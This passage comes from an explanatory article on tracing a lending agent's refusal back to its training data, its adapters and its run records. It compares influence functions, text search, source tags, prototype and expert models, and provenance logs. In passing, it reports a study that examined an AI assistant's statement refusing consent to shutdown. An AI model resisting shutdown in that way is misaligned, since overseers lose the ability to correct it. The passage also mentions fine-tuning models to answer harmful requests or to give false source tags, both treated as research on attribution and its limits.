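| Ben and Chen | 23 |
| Ana, Ben and Chen | 24 |

Adding Ben's records to the base model raises the estimate by 6 points. Adding them to Ana's or Chen's records also raises it by 6, and adding them to both raises it by 9. The formula gives these four effects weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so Ben's Shapley value is 7 points. The same calculation gives −1 for Ana and −4 for Chen. The three values add up to 2, the difference between the full adapter and the base model. This property is useful for dividing a payment, and leave-one-out scores don't have it.

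The two measures disagree about Ana's records. Removing them from the full pool lowers the estimate by a point, so by the leave-one-out measure they counted slightly against the baker. Adding them to any other combination lowers the estimate, so by the Shapley measure they counted slightly in the baker's favour. Both results are correct, so a network that promises to pay for "influence" has to define the term before anyone can check its calculations.

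The number of training runs roughly doubles with every extra contributor. Three contributors require seven runs, but 20 require more than a million. In practice, people sample some of the combinations of contributors, or replace retraining with one of the estimates that need less computation.

### What the first large studies found

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. In one case, they examined an AI assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared words with this statement, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew have to leave behind a computer called Hal.

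The answers also seem to have come from a great many passages, each with a small effect. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 per cent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, an increase of about 10 per cent, were rare, and no passage scored above 1 in the eight cases plotted for the largest model.

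That would make payment by influence difficult for a base model, since most contributors would be owed tiny amounts that are hard to distinguish from error. This may not hold for an adapter trained on 1,000 records. The study covered only some of the weights and a fraction of the pretraining data. It checked the scores mainly against the local experiment that Bae and colleagues described, because retraining would have taken too much compute.

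Chang and colleagues asked whether the passages that influence a model's answer are the ones that state it. Using an 8-billion-parameter model, they ranked all 365 million passages of C4 for each of 5,415 facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that matches shared words.

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, with at least one in its top ten for 84.5 per cent of facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. When the researchers gave the model one further training step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83.

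Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported an answer indirectly. For example, a passage that gave a Dutch poet's birthplace as Amsterdam could have helped the model infer his native language. Other passages only made a word such as "English" a more likely answer to any question about language. A few looked irrelevant, including a podcast announcement that ranked first for a query about the city where Cadillac began.

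The result is good evidence that stating a fact and influencing an answer are different things, but weaker evidence that TrackStar finds the passages that mattered in the original training. The test takes an extra training step from the finished weights, which is close to what a gradient method calculates, so it probably favours TrackStar over BM25.

The study also showed how much a test can depend on the number of candidates. TRAK had done fairly well at picking the right sentence from about 300 alternatives. With 19.6 million to choose from, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.401 to 0.001. Chang and colleagues traced much of this drop to how TRAK computed gradients and to the fact that it didn't scale them to equal length. Without that scaling, long passages with large gradients can rank first for almost any question.

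### Do influence functions fail on language models?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion weights with LoRA, as the lender does, and found that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks.

In one experiment, researchers mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and trained a model until it would answer harmful requests. They then checked how often each method ranked a harmful training example first when given a harmful answer. The table gives the results for Llama 2. Gradient similarity is an influence function without the curvature matrix, while DataInf includes an approximation of that matrix. RepSim ignores gradients and compares the model's internal activity on two texts.

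| Harmful share of training examples | Gradient similarity | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 95.0 per cent | 92.5 per cent | 97.5 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 29.2 per cent | 52.5 per cent | 97.5 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 7.3 per cent | 97.7 per cent |

Both influence methods did no better than chance on the last mixture, where choosing at random would find a harmful example 8 per cent of the time. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf's top result was a harmless example about recycling paper. Influence functions did much better on a set of arithmetic problems, where they matched at least 94 per cent of cases to a training example of the same type.

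Li and colleagues give three explanations. The approximations to the curvature matrix are poor, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and a change in a model's weights may be a poor indicator of its behaviour. For the third, they compared a model trained on harmful data with one trained on harmless data. Both models' weights had moved the same distance from the original (0.13 on their scale), but attacks succeeded about 91 per cent of the time against the first model and less than 1 per cent of the time against the second.

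This third argument is the weakest, because two models can move equally far in different directions, and an influence function measures only movement that affects the output in question. The first explanation also needs qualifying. Li and colleagues argue that damping makes the inverse matrix almost the same in every direction, so the curvature hardly matters, but this holds only where the curvature is much smaller than the damping. With damping of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, leaving out the curvature would make the result about 100 times too large.

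A more serious objection is that the test counts a method as right when it finds an example of the same kind as the answer, which RepSim is well suited to do. Chang and colleagues' results show that related text and influential text can be different. If the lender used RepSim on the baker's refusal, it would probably find loans to other bakers, whether or not those loans had affected the estimate. Li and colleagues also retrained models on the examples that each method selected, and RepSim's selections gave better models on two of three datasets. This supports their conclusion, but choosing good examples to train on is a different task from finding the ones that caused an answer.

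The formula they tested also didn't scale gradients to equal length, a step that Chang and colleagues found essential. This omission may explain why gradient similarity scored well below chance.

Later studies partly support the use of curvature. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group found in 2025 that EK-FAC and its simpler relative K-FAC approximate influence more accurately than methods without curvature. It also reports that another group found that methods with and without curvature often gave matching results. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of deleting or reweighting examples.

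Cathy Jiao and colleagues released the DATE-LM benchmark in 2025 to settle such disputes with shared tests. It scores methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best at all three, simpler methods were sometimes competitive, and the results depended on how each task was set up. The lender would therefore have to test methods on its own loan data instead of choosing one by its overall reputation.

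### Tests against retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more direct test. They chose a grammatical pattern, removed every sentence they could find that contained it, and trained a second model from scratch on the rest. When the second model couldn't handle the pattern, they had good evidence that the first had learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of those sentences were in each method's top ten.

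For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten contained the pattern. For those like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent did, although BM25 found the right sentences every time by matching words like "himself". For facts, the best result was 35 per cent. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest.

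Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain the pattern in "hurt himself", but it could help a model learn it. For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten results mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The model could evidently get many answers right from indirect evidence, so a method that points to other sentences isn't always wrong.

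These were small GPT-2-type models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Each was trained only once, so the study doesn't measure how much the rankings would vary between runs. Even so, it is some of the strongest evidence available, because it used retraining to establish which data mattered before scoring the methods.

Part of the error arises because the formula doesn't match how developers train models. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow the training run. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries some of each step's movement into the next.

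Deng and colleagues removed an example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run exactly and measured the effect. They scored the estimates by their rank correlation with the measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a Llama model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the standard formula scored between 0.16 and 0.33, depending on the learning rate. A version that accounted for the AdamW optimizer scored between 0.28 and 0.67. For GPT-2, this correction raised the range from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84.

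The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example. If the lender's program happened to use Ana's records early in training and Chen's late, Ana's scores would be less reliable than Chen's. A lower learning rate would make the estimates more accurate, but the lender would have to choose it before training, and it might produce a worse adapter.

The choice of method can also change which training data gets credit. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate program that compares meanings, or only shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, while methods of different types agreed little, to a degree that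 depended on the task. This low agreement was stable across models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

If Ben's records rank highest under one method and Chen's under another, the lender can't assume the difference is noise, because the methods may be measuring different things. This matters for any network that pays for data according to its influence, as OpenLedger promises to do.

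### From pretraining to the adapter's output

Most of these tests cover a single stage of training, but the baker's refusal depends on at least two, pretraining and adapter training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that influence functions calculated from the final model can't distinguish the effects of data in pretraining from its effects in fine-tuning.

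A passage from pretraining can affect the refusal in two ways. It can change the base weights that the agent uses to assess the baker, and it can change what the adapter learns, since the lender trains the adapter on top of those weights. If θ stands for the base weights and a for the adapter, a small change Δθ in the base weights changes the output by:

Δf ≈ [ ∂f/∂θ + (∂f/∂a)(da/dθ) ] Δθ

The first term covers the direct effect, with the adapter held fixed. The second covers the indirect effect. In it, da/dθ describes how the finished adapter would differ if the lender had trained it on a slightly different base model. An influence function for pretraining supplies Δθ. Suppose a web page led the base model to associate the baker's postcode with debt. Without the page, the base model might estimate a lower risk, but the adapter might learn the same association from Ben's records and cancel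 some of the difference.

Hongge Chen and colleagues published a multi-stage influence function of this general kind in 2020, for models pretrained on one task and fine-tuned on another. In 2025 Yuntai Bao and colleagues combined the idea with EK-FAC to apply it to language models with billions of weights when fine-tuning changes all of them. The lender's system instead has a frozen base model and an adapter, so it would need a version based on the two terms above. Each stage also adds approximations, and the errors can build up.

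The larger obstacle is getting the base model's pretraining data. The lender would also need to store the gradients. If TrackStar's index grew in proportion to the text, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would take up about 8,000 terabytes. For now, a lender could estimate the influence of its own 1,000 records, but would probably have to treat the base model as a single source.

### Random seeds

All of these comparisons assume that the two training runs differ only in the data removed. But the training program's random choices, which depend on a number called the random seed, also affect the result. If the lender trained again on the same 1,000 records with a different seed, the baker's estimate would probably change.

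Suppose the lender trains 100 adapters on all the records, each with a different seed, and the estimates average 24 per cent with a standard deviation of 3. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, about 91 of the adapters would put the baker above the 20 per cent limit. A single run without one of Ana's records might give 22 instead of 24, but the seed alone could easily cause that difference.

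In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for this variation by trying to predict how removing data would change the distribution of outputs over many training runs, rather than the output of one model. If the average without Ben's records is 15 per cent, with the same standard deviation, only about five adapters in 100 would refuse the baker. Ben's records then raise the chance of a refusal from about 5 to 91 per cent. This describes their effect better than a single difference of 9 points because it shows how often the decision would change.

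Data can matter in this sense without changing the average. Suppose removing some of Chen's records left the average at 24 but doubled the standard deviation to 6. The baker's chance of staying below the limit would rise from about 9 to 25 per cent. A method that measured only changes in the average would give those records a score of zero.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use this approach to show that influence functions are a limiting case of unrolling. Their derivation doesn't assume that the loss has a single lowest point, so it gives influence functions a firmer theoretical basis for deep networks than the original derivation did. Approximating the curvature still introduces errors.

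Measuring a distribution by retraining takes many runs, and smaller effects require more. With a standard deviation of 3, one run with Ben's records and one without would often be enough to detect a difference of 9 points. Clearly detecting Ana's one-point effect would take about 72 runs of each kind. To measure all seven combinations of contributors that precisely, the lender would need 504 runs. At ten minutes each, they would take 84 hours on one GPU, which is practical before dividing a large payment. Measuring each of the 1,000 records separately would take 72,000 runs and probably miss most of their effects, since a single record is likely to matter far less than all of Ana's together.

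Averaging over seeds suits payments, because a contributor's earnings shouldn't depend on the luck of one training run. The engineer examining the refusal, however, needs to explain what one particular adapter did. If that adapter learned an odd rule because of the order in which it saw Ben's records, an average over 100 other adapters could hide the fault. To find it, the engineer needs a method that follows the actual run, along with the batch order and checkpoints that the lender saved during training.

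## Text search and models that keep sources separate

Estimating influence takes a lot of computation, and different methods often produce different results about which data mattered. An engineer can instead search the training text for the words of an output, which needs no gradients or retraining. A developer can also build a model so that each source's data affects only its own part of the model, and the lender could switch that part off.

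### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so search systems sort the text in advance. The usual tool is a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, illustrate the method with the string "aabaca", which has six suffixes. In alphabetical order, they are:

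| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| aabaca | 1 |
| abaca | 2 |
| aca | 4 |
| baca | 3 |
| ca | 5 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same letters next to each other. The first four begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times, at positions 6, 1, 2 and 4. To find them, a program compares the search term with the middle entry in the list to determine which half to search, then repeats the step with that half. Doubling the length of the text adds one step, so searching a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps.

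Infini-gram builds its suffix array from tokens instead of letters, using two bytes to store each token and five for its entry in the array. An index of 1.4 trillion tokens filled about 10 terabytes and took two days to build on one large computer. The program could then count the occurrences of any phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. At seven bytes per token, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would need 105 terabytes, compared with roughly 8,000 terabytes for an index of gradients like TrackStar's.

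### From an answer to a list of documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace answers from the OLMo family of language models to their training data. The Allen Institute for AI develops these models and publishes the data. For the largest model covered, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data for fine-tuning.

OLMoTrace starts by finding the longest match from each position in the answer. This takes one search per position, even if the rest of the answer never occurs in the training data. Suppose the answer is "abc" and the training text is "aabaca". In the sorted list of suffixes, "abc" would go between "abaca" and "aca". It shares its first two letters with "abaca" and only the first with "aca", so the longest match is "ab". The program can skip all other suffixes because the longest match is always next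 to where the search term would go.

The system then discards matches that lie inside longer ones, continue past the end of a sentence, or start or end partway through a word. It scores each remaining match by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. For example, if two tokens each make up 1 in 100 of the training text, the pair scores 1 in 10,000. OLMoTrace keeps the matches with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or contain rare tokens. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the researchers' test.

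For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if more than ten contain the phrase. It then uses BM25, the word-matching method, to rank the documents by how well they match the question and answer combined. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

An expert rated the relevance of an early version's results from 0 to 3. The first document listed averaged 1.90 and the first five averaged 1.43, so even highly ranked documents were often only partly relevant.

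### What a match establishes

In one example, OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, using words that also appear in its training data. A user can open the matching web page and judge whether it is reliable. A rights holder can use the same search to find a copied passage and show that it was in the training data.

A text match doesn't establish that the matched document caused the output. Ten pages might contain the same phrase, and removing any one of them might not change the output. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence that it is correct.

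Short matches also occur by chance. In one infini-gram experiment, researchers compared human-written documents with a collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing text from the collection that overlapped heavily with the documents. At the median position in the documents, the previous six tokens still appeared together somewhere in the collection. Ordinary phrases and names are enough to produce this much overlap, so a six-token match in a model's answer is weak evidence of copying.

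A long match is much stronger evidence, but it can still mislead. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from a mathematics dataset and checked whether they could reproduce what followed. A model trained on the dataset closely reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents, but one that had never trained on it still reproduced 0.1 per cent, about ten documents, apparently because their openings left little choice about how to continue.

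The lack of a match is just as hard to interpret, because training data can influence an answer without sharing its wording, and a small change in wording can hide a direct source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on excerpts of 7 tokens, but scored 30 to 45 points lower on excerpts longer than 15 tokens, on a 100-point scale that measures how near the top a method ranks the true source. Each renamed variable broke a long match into short pieces that many other files also contained.

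The baker's refusal is even harder to trace by its wording. The agent may output only "Declined", a word that probably appears in millions of the base model's training documents, and OLMoTrace would show ten of them at random. Searching the loan pool would return every record containing the word, whoever contributed it. A network that paid for text matches, as secondary accounts say OpenLedger does for large models, would have no sensible way to divide the fee for this decision.

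A longer explanation would give the search more text to match. But if the agent quoted the baker's bank statement, a match for those words in the training data would be a coincidence.

### Finding documents that support an answer

A search for exact words can miss a paraphrased source and return a document that only mentions the same names. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test of whether a method can distinguish the source from such a document. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then trained nine open-weight models on the articles. Because the facts were invented, a model that gets one right almost certainly learned it from an article or one of its variants.

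The variants include paraphrases, which keep the facts, and "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and style but remove or change the facts needed for the test questions. For example, if an article says that an imaginary bridge opened in 1931, its anti-document might describe the bridge in nearly the same words but leave out the date, so it wouldn't support the answer "1931".

The researchers trained a small network, ScoringModel, to convert answers and documents into lists of numbers that it can compare. Training moves an answer's list closer to those of the documents that support it, and further from those of unrelated documents, similar documents and anti-documents. They trained it on 80 per cent of the articles and tested it on the rest.

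Recall@10 is the percentage of questions for which a valid version of the right article appears in the top ten results. The table shows its average over the nine models, using the best of 11 existing search methods for each model and type of question.

| Type of question | Best search method | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
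| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

In an abstract on Microsoft's website, Li and colleagues report a comparison with seven search methods instead of 11, and a rise from 35.0 to 52.2.

The improvement is large, but ScoringModel still leaves the right article out of its top ten nearly half the time. Short answers are part of the problem. For one model with 8 billion weights, a standard search method found the right article for 33 per cent of plain questions when given both the question and the answer, but only 4 per cent when given the answer alone.

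The test also measures whether a document supports an answer, not whether it influenced the answer. The models seem to have been trained on the anti-documents along with the other variants, so an anti-document could have affected an answer without containing the fact in question. Li and colleagues therefore say that a high rank doesn't prove a document caused an answer.

This kind of search would be useful if the agent's output had included a rule about overdrafts and the engineer wanted to find the rule's source. It is less useful for the risk estimate. No loan record contains the conclusion that this baker should be refused, so there may be no supporting document to find.

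### Copying and addition

Some researchers want to change how models learn so that less has to be reconstructed afterwards. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, argues that two basic operations in AI development destroy attribution and control.

The first operation is copying. Once Ana gives the lender a copy of her records, she can't control what the lender does with it. The second is addition. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, points out that 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 both equal 7, so nobody can recover the original numbers from the total. Storing the numbers side by side, as (1, 6), would preserve both. Training repeatedly adds together the effects of different examples.

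OpenMined's goal is "attribution-based control", in which data owners would decide which of a model's predictions their data could support, and users would decide which sources to rely on. For example, Ana could let the lender use her records to assess farmers but not bakers.

The addition argument is correct about finished weights, but it doesn't rule out attribution by someone who also has the training records. Anyone who knows that the total came from 1 and 6 can work out what it would be without the 6. Training is harder to undo, because removing one record also changes every later step. Influence methods use the training data as well as the weights, so OpenMined overstates the problem when it says they try to recover information that addition has already destroyed.

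Complete separation would also make a poor model. Grammar and arithmetic appear in almost every source, and a model learns them by combining many examples. OpenMined therefore proposes a shared part for common patterns and separate parts for knowledge from particular sources. To keep the two apart, it suggests differential privacy, which limits each source's effect and adds random noise, so that the shared part learns mainly patterns found in many sources.

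The proposal depends on three assumptions that OpenMined says still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, divide the latter by source, and combine the parts efficiently. OpenMined cites an experiment in which differential privacy lowered accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from 98.3 to 90 per cent. In another, training on separate, dissimilar sets of digits lowered accuracy from 98.69 to 96.29 per cent. These small image models are a poor guide to how much accuracy a language model would lose.

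### Learned source tags

*DebugLM* describes a way to train a model to label its answers with a source dataset, without separating the model's weights by source. Each dataset gets a tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. The developer trains the model on two versions of each example, one with just the question and answer, and one that adds a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. An engineer can later put the marker before any question, and the model will add a tag to its answer.

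The researchers trained two models, each with about 8 billion weights, on five datasets that included medical advice and facts about invented authors. On new questions, the tag matched the dataset the question came from about 96 per cent of the time. A classifier with 1 billion weights, trained to sort answers by dataset, was right about 98 per cent of the time. It had no access to the larger model's weights, so a high score is possible without knowing what influenced the answer. Recognising the kind of material each dataset contains may be enough.

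The tags did work better for very short answers. When the researchers turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, the text-matching methods failed badly, but the tags remained accurate because the model could still use the question when it produced them. The model could likewise use the baker's application to tag a one-word refusal. A tag for Ben would then suggest that the application resembled Ben's records, not that his records had raised the baker's estimated risk.

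In another test, each question needed facts from two sources. The researchers ran it ten times and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. DebugLM succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, but this scoring rule doesn't penalise wrong tags alongside the right ones.

A developer can also block a dataset by putting its tag before a question. When a tag was blocked, the models refused nearly all questions related to that dataset and almost none of the others. Blocking Chen's tag would only make the model refuse to assess an application that resembled her records. It wouldn't show what the risk estimate would have been without her records, because their effect would still be in the weights.

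Llama 3's average accuracy on the five datasets was 73.0 per cent with the tags and 60.8 per cent after ordinary training, perhaps because the model saw each example more than once. On one dataset, however, accuracy fell from 74.9 to 68.3 per cent with the tags. The researchers acknowledge that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags.

### Prototypes in the output layer

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, separate the last step of a prediction into parts. A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The output layer then uses the hidden state to compute a score for each possible next token. In their design, PRISM, the hidden state z is a sum of a few learned patterns, called prototypes, and a remainder:

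z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

Each p is a prototype, each a is a positive number giving the strength of that prototype, and r is whatever the prototypes leave out. The output layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights W, so the scores divide in the same way:

Wz = a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + … + Wr

In an invented example, the word "declined" might score 2.4, of which 1.6 comes from a prototype for missed payments, 0.3 from a prototype for small businesses and 0.5 from the remainder.

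The researchers trained one model on children's stories and gave it a sentence saying that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little". One prototype supported "bit", another mainly supported words for practical help, and a third supported "love" and "care". Training pulls each prototype towards real passages in the training text, so an engineer can look up the passages closest to any active prototype.

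Whether PRISM matched an ordinary model depended on the training text. With 1.6 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of one dataset, PRISM averaged 48.95 per cent on seven tests, compared with 48.89 for the ordinary model. On another dataset, PRISM averaged 47.3 per cent to the ordinary model's 49.7, and needed 50 billion tokens to catch up. PRISM trained at 97 per cent of the normal speed.

PRISM also makes influence estimates faster. Each token activates only a few prototypes, so a program can store those activations in advance instead of computing a large gradient for every training example. In a test on a small model with five prompts, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but Ley and colleagues did not check either ranking by retraining.

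The prototypes represent kinds of text, not contributors, so a prototype for missed payments could draw on Ana's, Ben's and Chen's records. All the layers before the output are shared too.

This limits what an engineer can learn by switching a prototype off. In one experiment, the researchers strongly suppressed 86 of the 16,384 prototypes to reduce sexual content. The average score for such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while text quality hardly changed. Suppressing prototypes is a useful way to control a model, but it doesn't show what a model trained without the same passages would have written, because the earlier layers still reflect what they learned from those passages.

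### Separately trained experts

FlexOlmo gives each data owner a separate set of weights. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which each layer has several alternative sets of weights, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token. Developers usually train all the experts together on pooled data, but Shi and colleagues start with a public model of 7 billion weights and let each owner train one new expert privately.

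During this training, each owner leaves the public model's own expert unchanged, along with its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Training with the same fixed parts helps the new experts work together later. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers that the router uses to decide which tokens to send to that owner's expert. The owners hand over the trained weights but keep their data, and the developer places the experts side by side in one model.

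No expert's training uses another owner's private data, so deleting an expert and its router entry should leave the same model as if that owner had never taken part. An optional step weakens this guarantee by tuning the whole router on public documents chosen because they resemble the owners' data. To remove every trace of an expert, a developer would have to delete it and then repeat this step. In a test with four experts, skipping the step lowered the average score from 47.8 to 46.7.

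In the same test, the public model alone scored 36.9. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but its training took about twice as much computation. With the same computation, and therefore half the data, it scored 46.3. Keeping the sources separate thus lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with training on everything, but did not lower it when computation was equal.

FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run because several experts are active at once. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

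In a larger version of FlexOlmo with eight experts, deleting the one trained on news made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. The attention layers and the public expert still contribute to every answer, and FlexOlmo can't separate the sources in the trillion tokens of public text used to train them.

### Switching off Chen's part

The loan pool is too small to train experts of this size. Each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, while Chen's 200 records contain about 100,000. The lender could still apply the same principle by training three separate adapters on one fixed base model and combining them when it assesses an application.

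Suppose the model estimates the baker's risk at 23 per cent with all three adapters on. The lender switches off Chen's adapter and reruns the application with the same policy, bank statement and settings. The estimate rises to 26 per cent, so Chen's adapter had been lowering it, though not enough to prevent the refusal. When the lender instead switches off only Ben's adapter, the estimate falls to 17 per cent and the agent approves the loan.

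This directly tests each contributor's part without retraining. The other weights are identical in both runs, so a new random seed can't cause the difference. The lender could also run all eight combinations of adapters in a few seconds and calculate exact Shapley values for this decision. With 20 contributors, running every combination would take about 12 days at one second each.

The results apply only to models built this way. If Ana, Ben and Chen had each made three loans to bakers, an adapter trained on the pooled records could learn from all nine, while each separate adapter could learn from only three. The lender might get a model that is easier to trace but less accurate for bakers.

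Switching off Chen's adapter also doesn't show which of her 200 records mattered. To find that out, the lender would still need influence estimates or more training runs. If Ben had copied some of her records, or the base model had learned from a published version of them, those copies would still affect the model's estimate.

The test also keeps the base model and the documents in the prompt the same, so it doesn't measure how much they contributed to the refusal. The lending policy alone might explain the refusal.

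## From the model's output to the agent's action

To find out whether the policy, the bank statement or the adapter led to the refusal, the engineer needs to know what the agent did between receiving the application and declining it. Suppose the agent called the model three times. In the first call, the model output a request for the program to open the lending policy and the baker's bank statement. In the second, it received the statement and generated a summary that listed a missed loan payment in March. In the third, it received the application, the policy, the statement and the summary, and output an instruction for the program to decline the application.

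A chatbot's answer to a single question usually depends on one prompt and one set of weights, but the refusal depends on three prompts, the last of which includes the model's own earlier output. Ben's records could have influenced both the summary and what the model then did with it. If the summary mistook a returned payment for a missed one, the final call may have applied the policy correctly to false information, and an engineer who examined only that call would find nothing wrong.

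An agent may also order its steps differently, repeat calls or branch when it runs the same task again, as Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS*. The engineer therefore needs a record of the run that went wrong, because a second run might not repeat the mistake.

### What a run record must hold

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV vocabulary to cover agents. It represents each model call as an activity that used a prompt and a particular model and generated a response. It links each tool execution, in which the agent runs other software, to the model calls that informed it and to the data it read and wrote. The record also includes the model's name, provider and settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

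Souza and colleagues applied the design to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics simulation scores the possible settings and an agent chooses one, based partly on its earlier choices. A print can have thousands of layers, and a mistake on layer 2 may affect all the rest. An engineer who notices a strange decision can follow the links back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor readings, then forward to the later layers. They demonstrated such searches on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They showed that an engineer can use the links to trace a run, but they did not show how often the links lead to the true cause of a fault.

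*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system with 15 types of entry, including file and network activity, human approvals and the software environment. The system identifies models, prompts and datasets by version and hash instead of by name. Together, the two designs suggest the following record for the baker.

| Entry | In the baker's run | What an engineer could find out |
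|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | All three calls in full | Where the missed payment first appeared |
| Documents | Versions and hashes of the policy and statement | Whether the agent read last year's policy |
| Memory | Any stored note, with its source and date | Whether another customer's case affected this one |
| Tool calls | Each request to other software, and the result | Whether a search returned the wrong file |
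| Model | Hashes of the base model and adapter, and the settings | Which training run produced the weights |
| Action | The request to decline, and any human approval | Who or what made the refusal final |
| Links | The earlier results that each call used | Whether the summary reached the final call |

Wu and colleagues found that ordinary logs list events in order but rarely record which earlier result a later call used. Their system reconstructs these links from exact matches, such as a file name that appears in one result and again in a later request. It treats weaker matches, such as shared words, only as candidates. To test the reconstruction, they have marked 234 links by hand in ten runs, but so far they describe the results only as promising. The lender can avoid this guesswork by recording the links during the run.

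### Protecting the record and checking the decision

NovaFabric signs each finished record, adds a timestamp from an outside authority and enters it in a log that permits only additions. If the baker complains in June, the lender can't replace the bank statement or delete the summary undetected, because the changed record would no longer match the signature. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, verification rejected all three kinds of alteration. Such protection is still uncommon. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, found little reporting of tamper-evident records for agents.

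As with a contribution record, whoever holds the key can sign a false run record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check will detect it. Records can also be incomplete. NovaFabric drops or summarises entries when its local storage is full, so that it never delays the agent. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call but only about 65 per cent of the evidence the scenarios should have produced, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent never opened a file.

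Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show that the decision was sound. If the model misread the returned payment, the record contains the statement, the false summary and the refusal, all with valid hashes and correct links, and replaying the stored responses produces the same refusal. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the summary with the statement, then check whether the policy requires a refusal in such a case. The record makes this much easier by keeping both texts.

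Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish evidence that supports a decision from information that only influenced it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Any explanation the agent wrote for the refusal is also an output, and may not describe what caused the decision.

### Scoring the parts of a run

A run can contain dozens of entries, and the engineer wants to know which ones mattered. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, propose showing the history to the model one entry at a time and measuring how likely the recorded action becomes. The score of entry i is:

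gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

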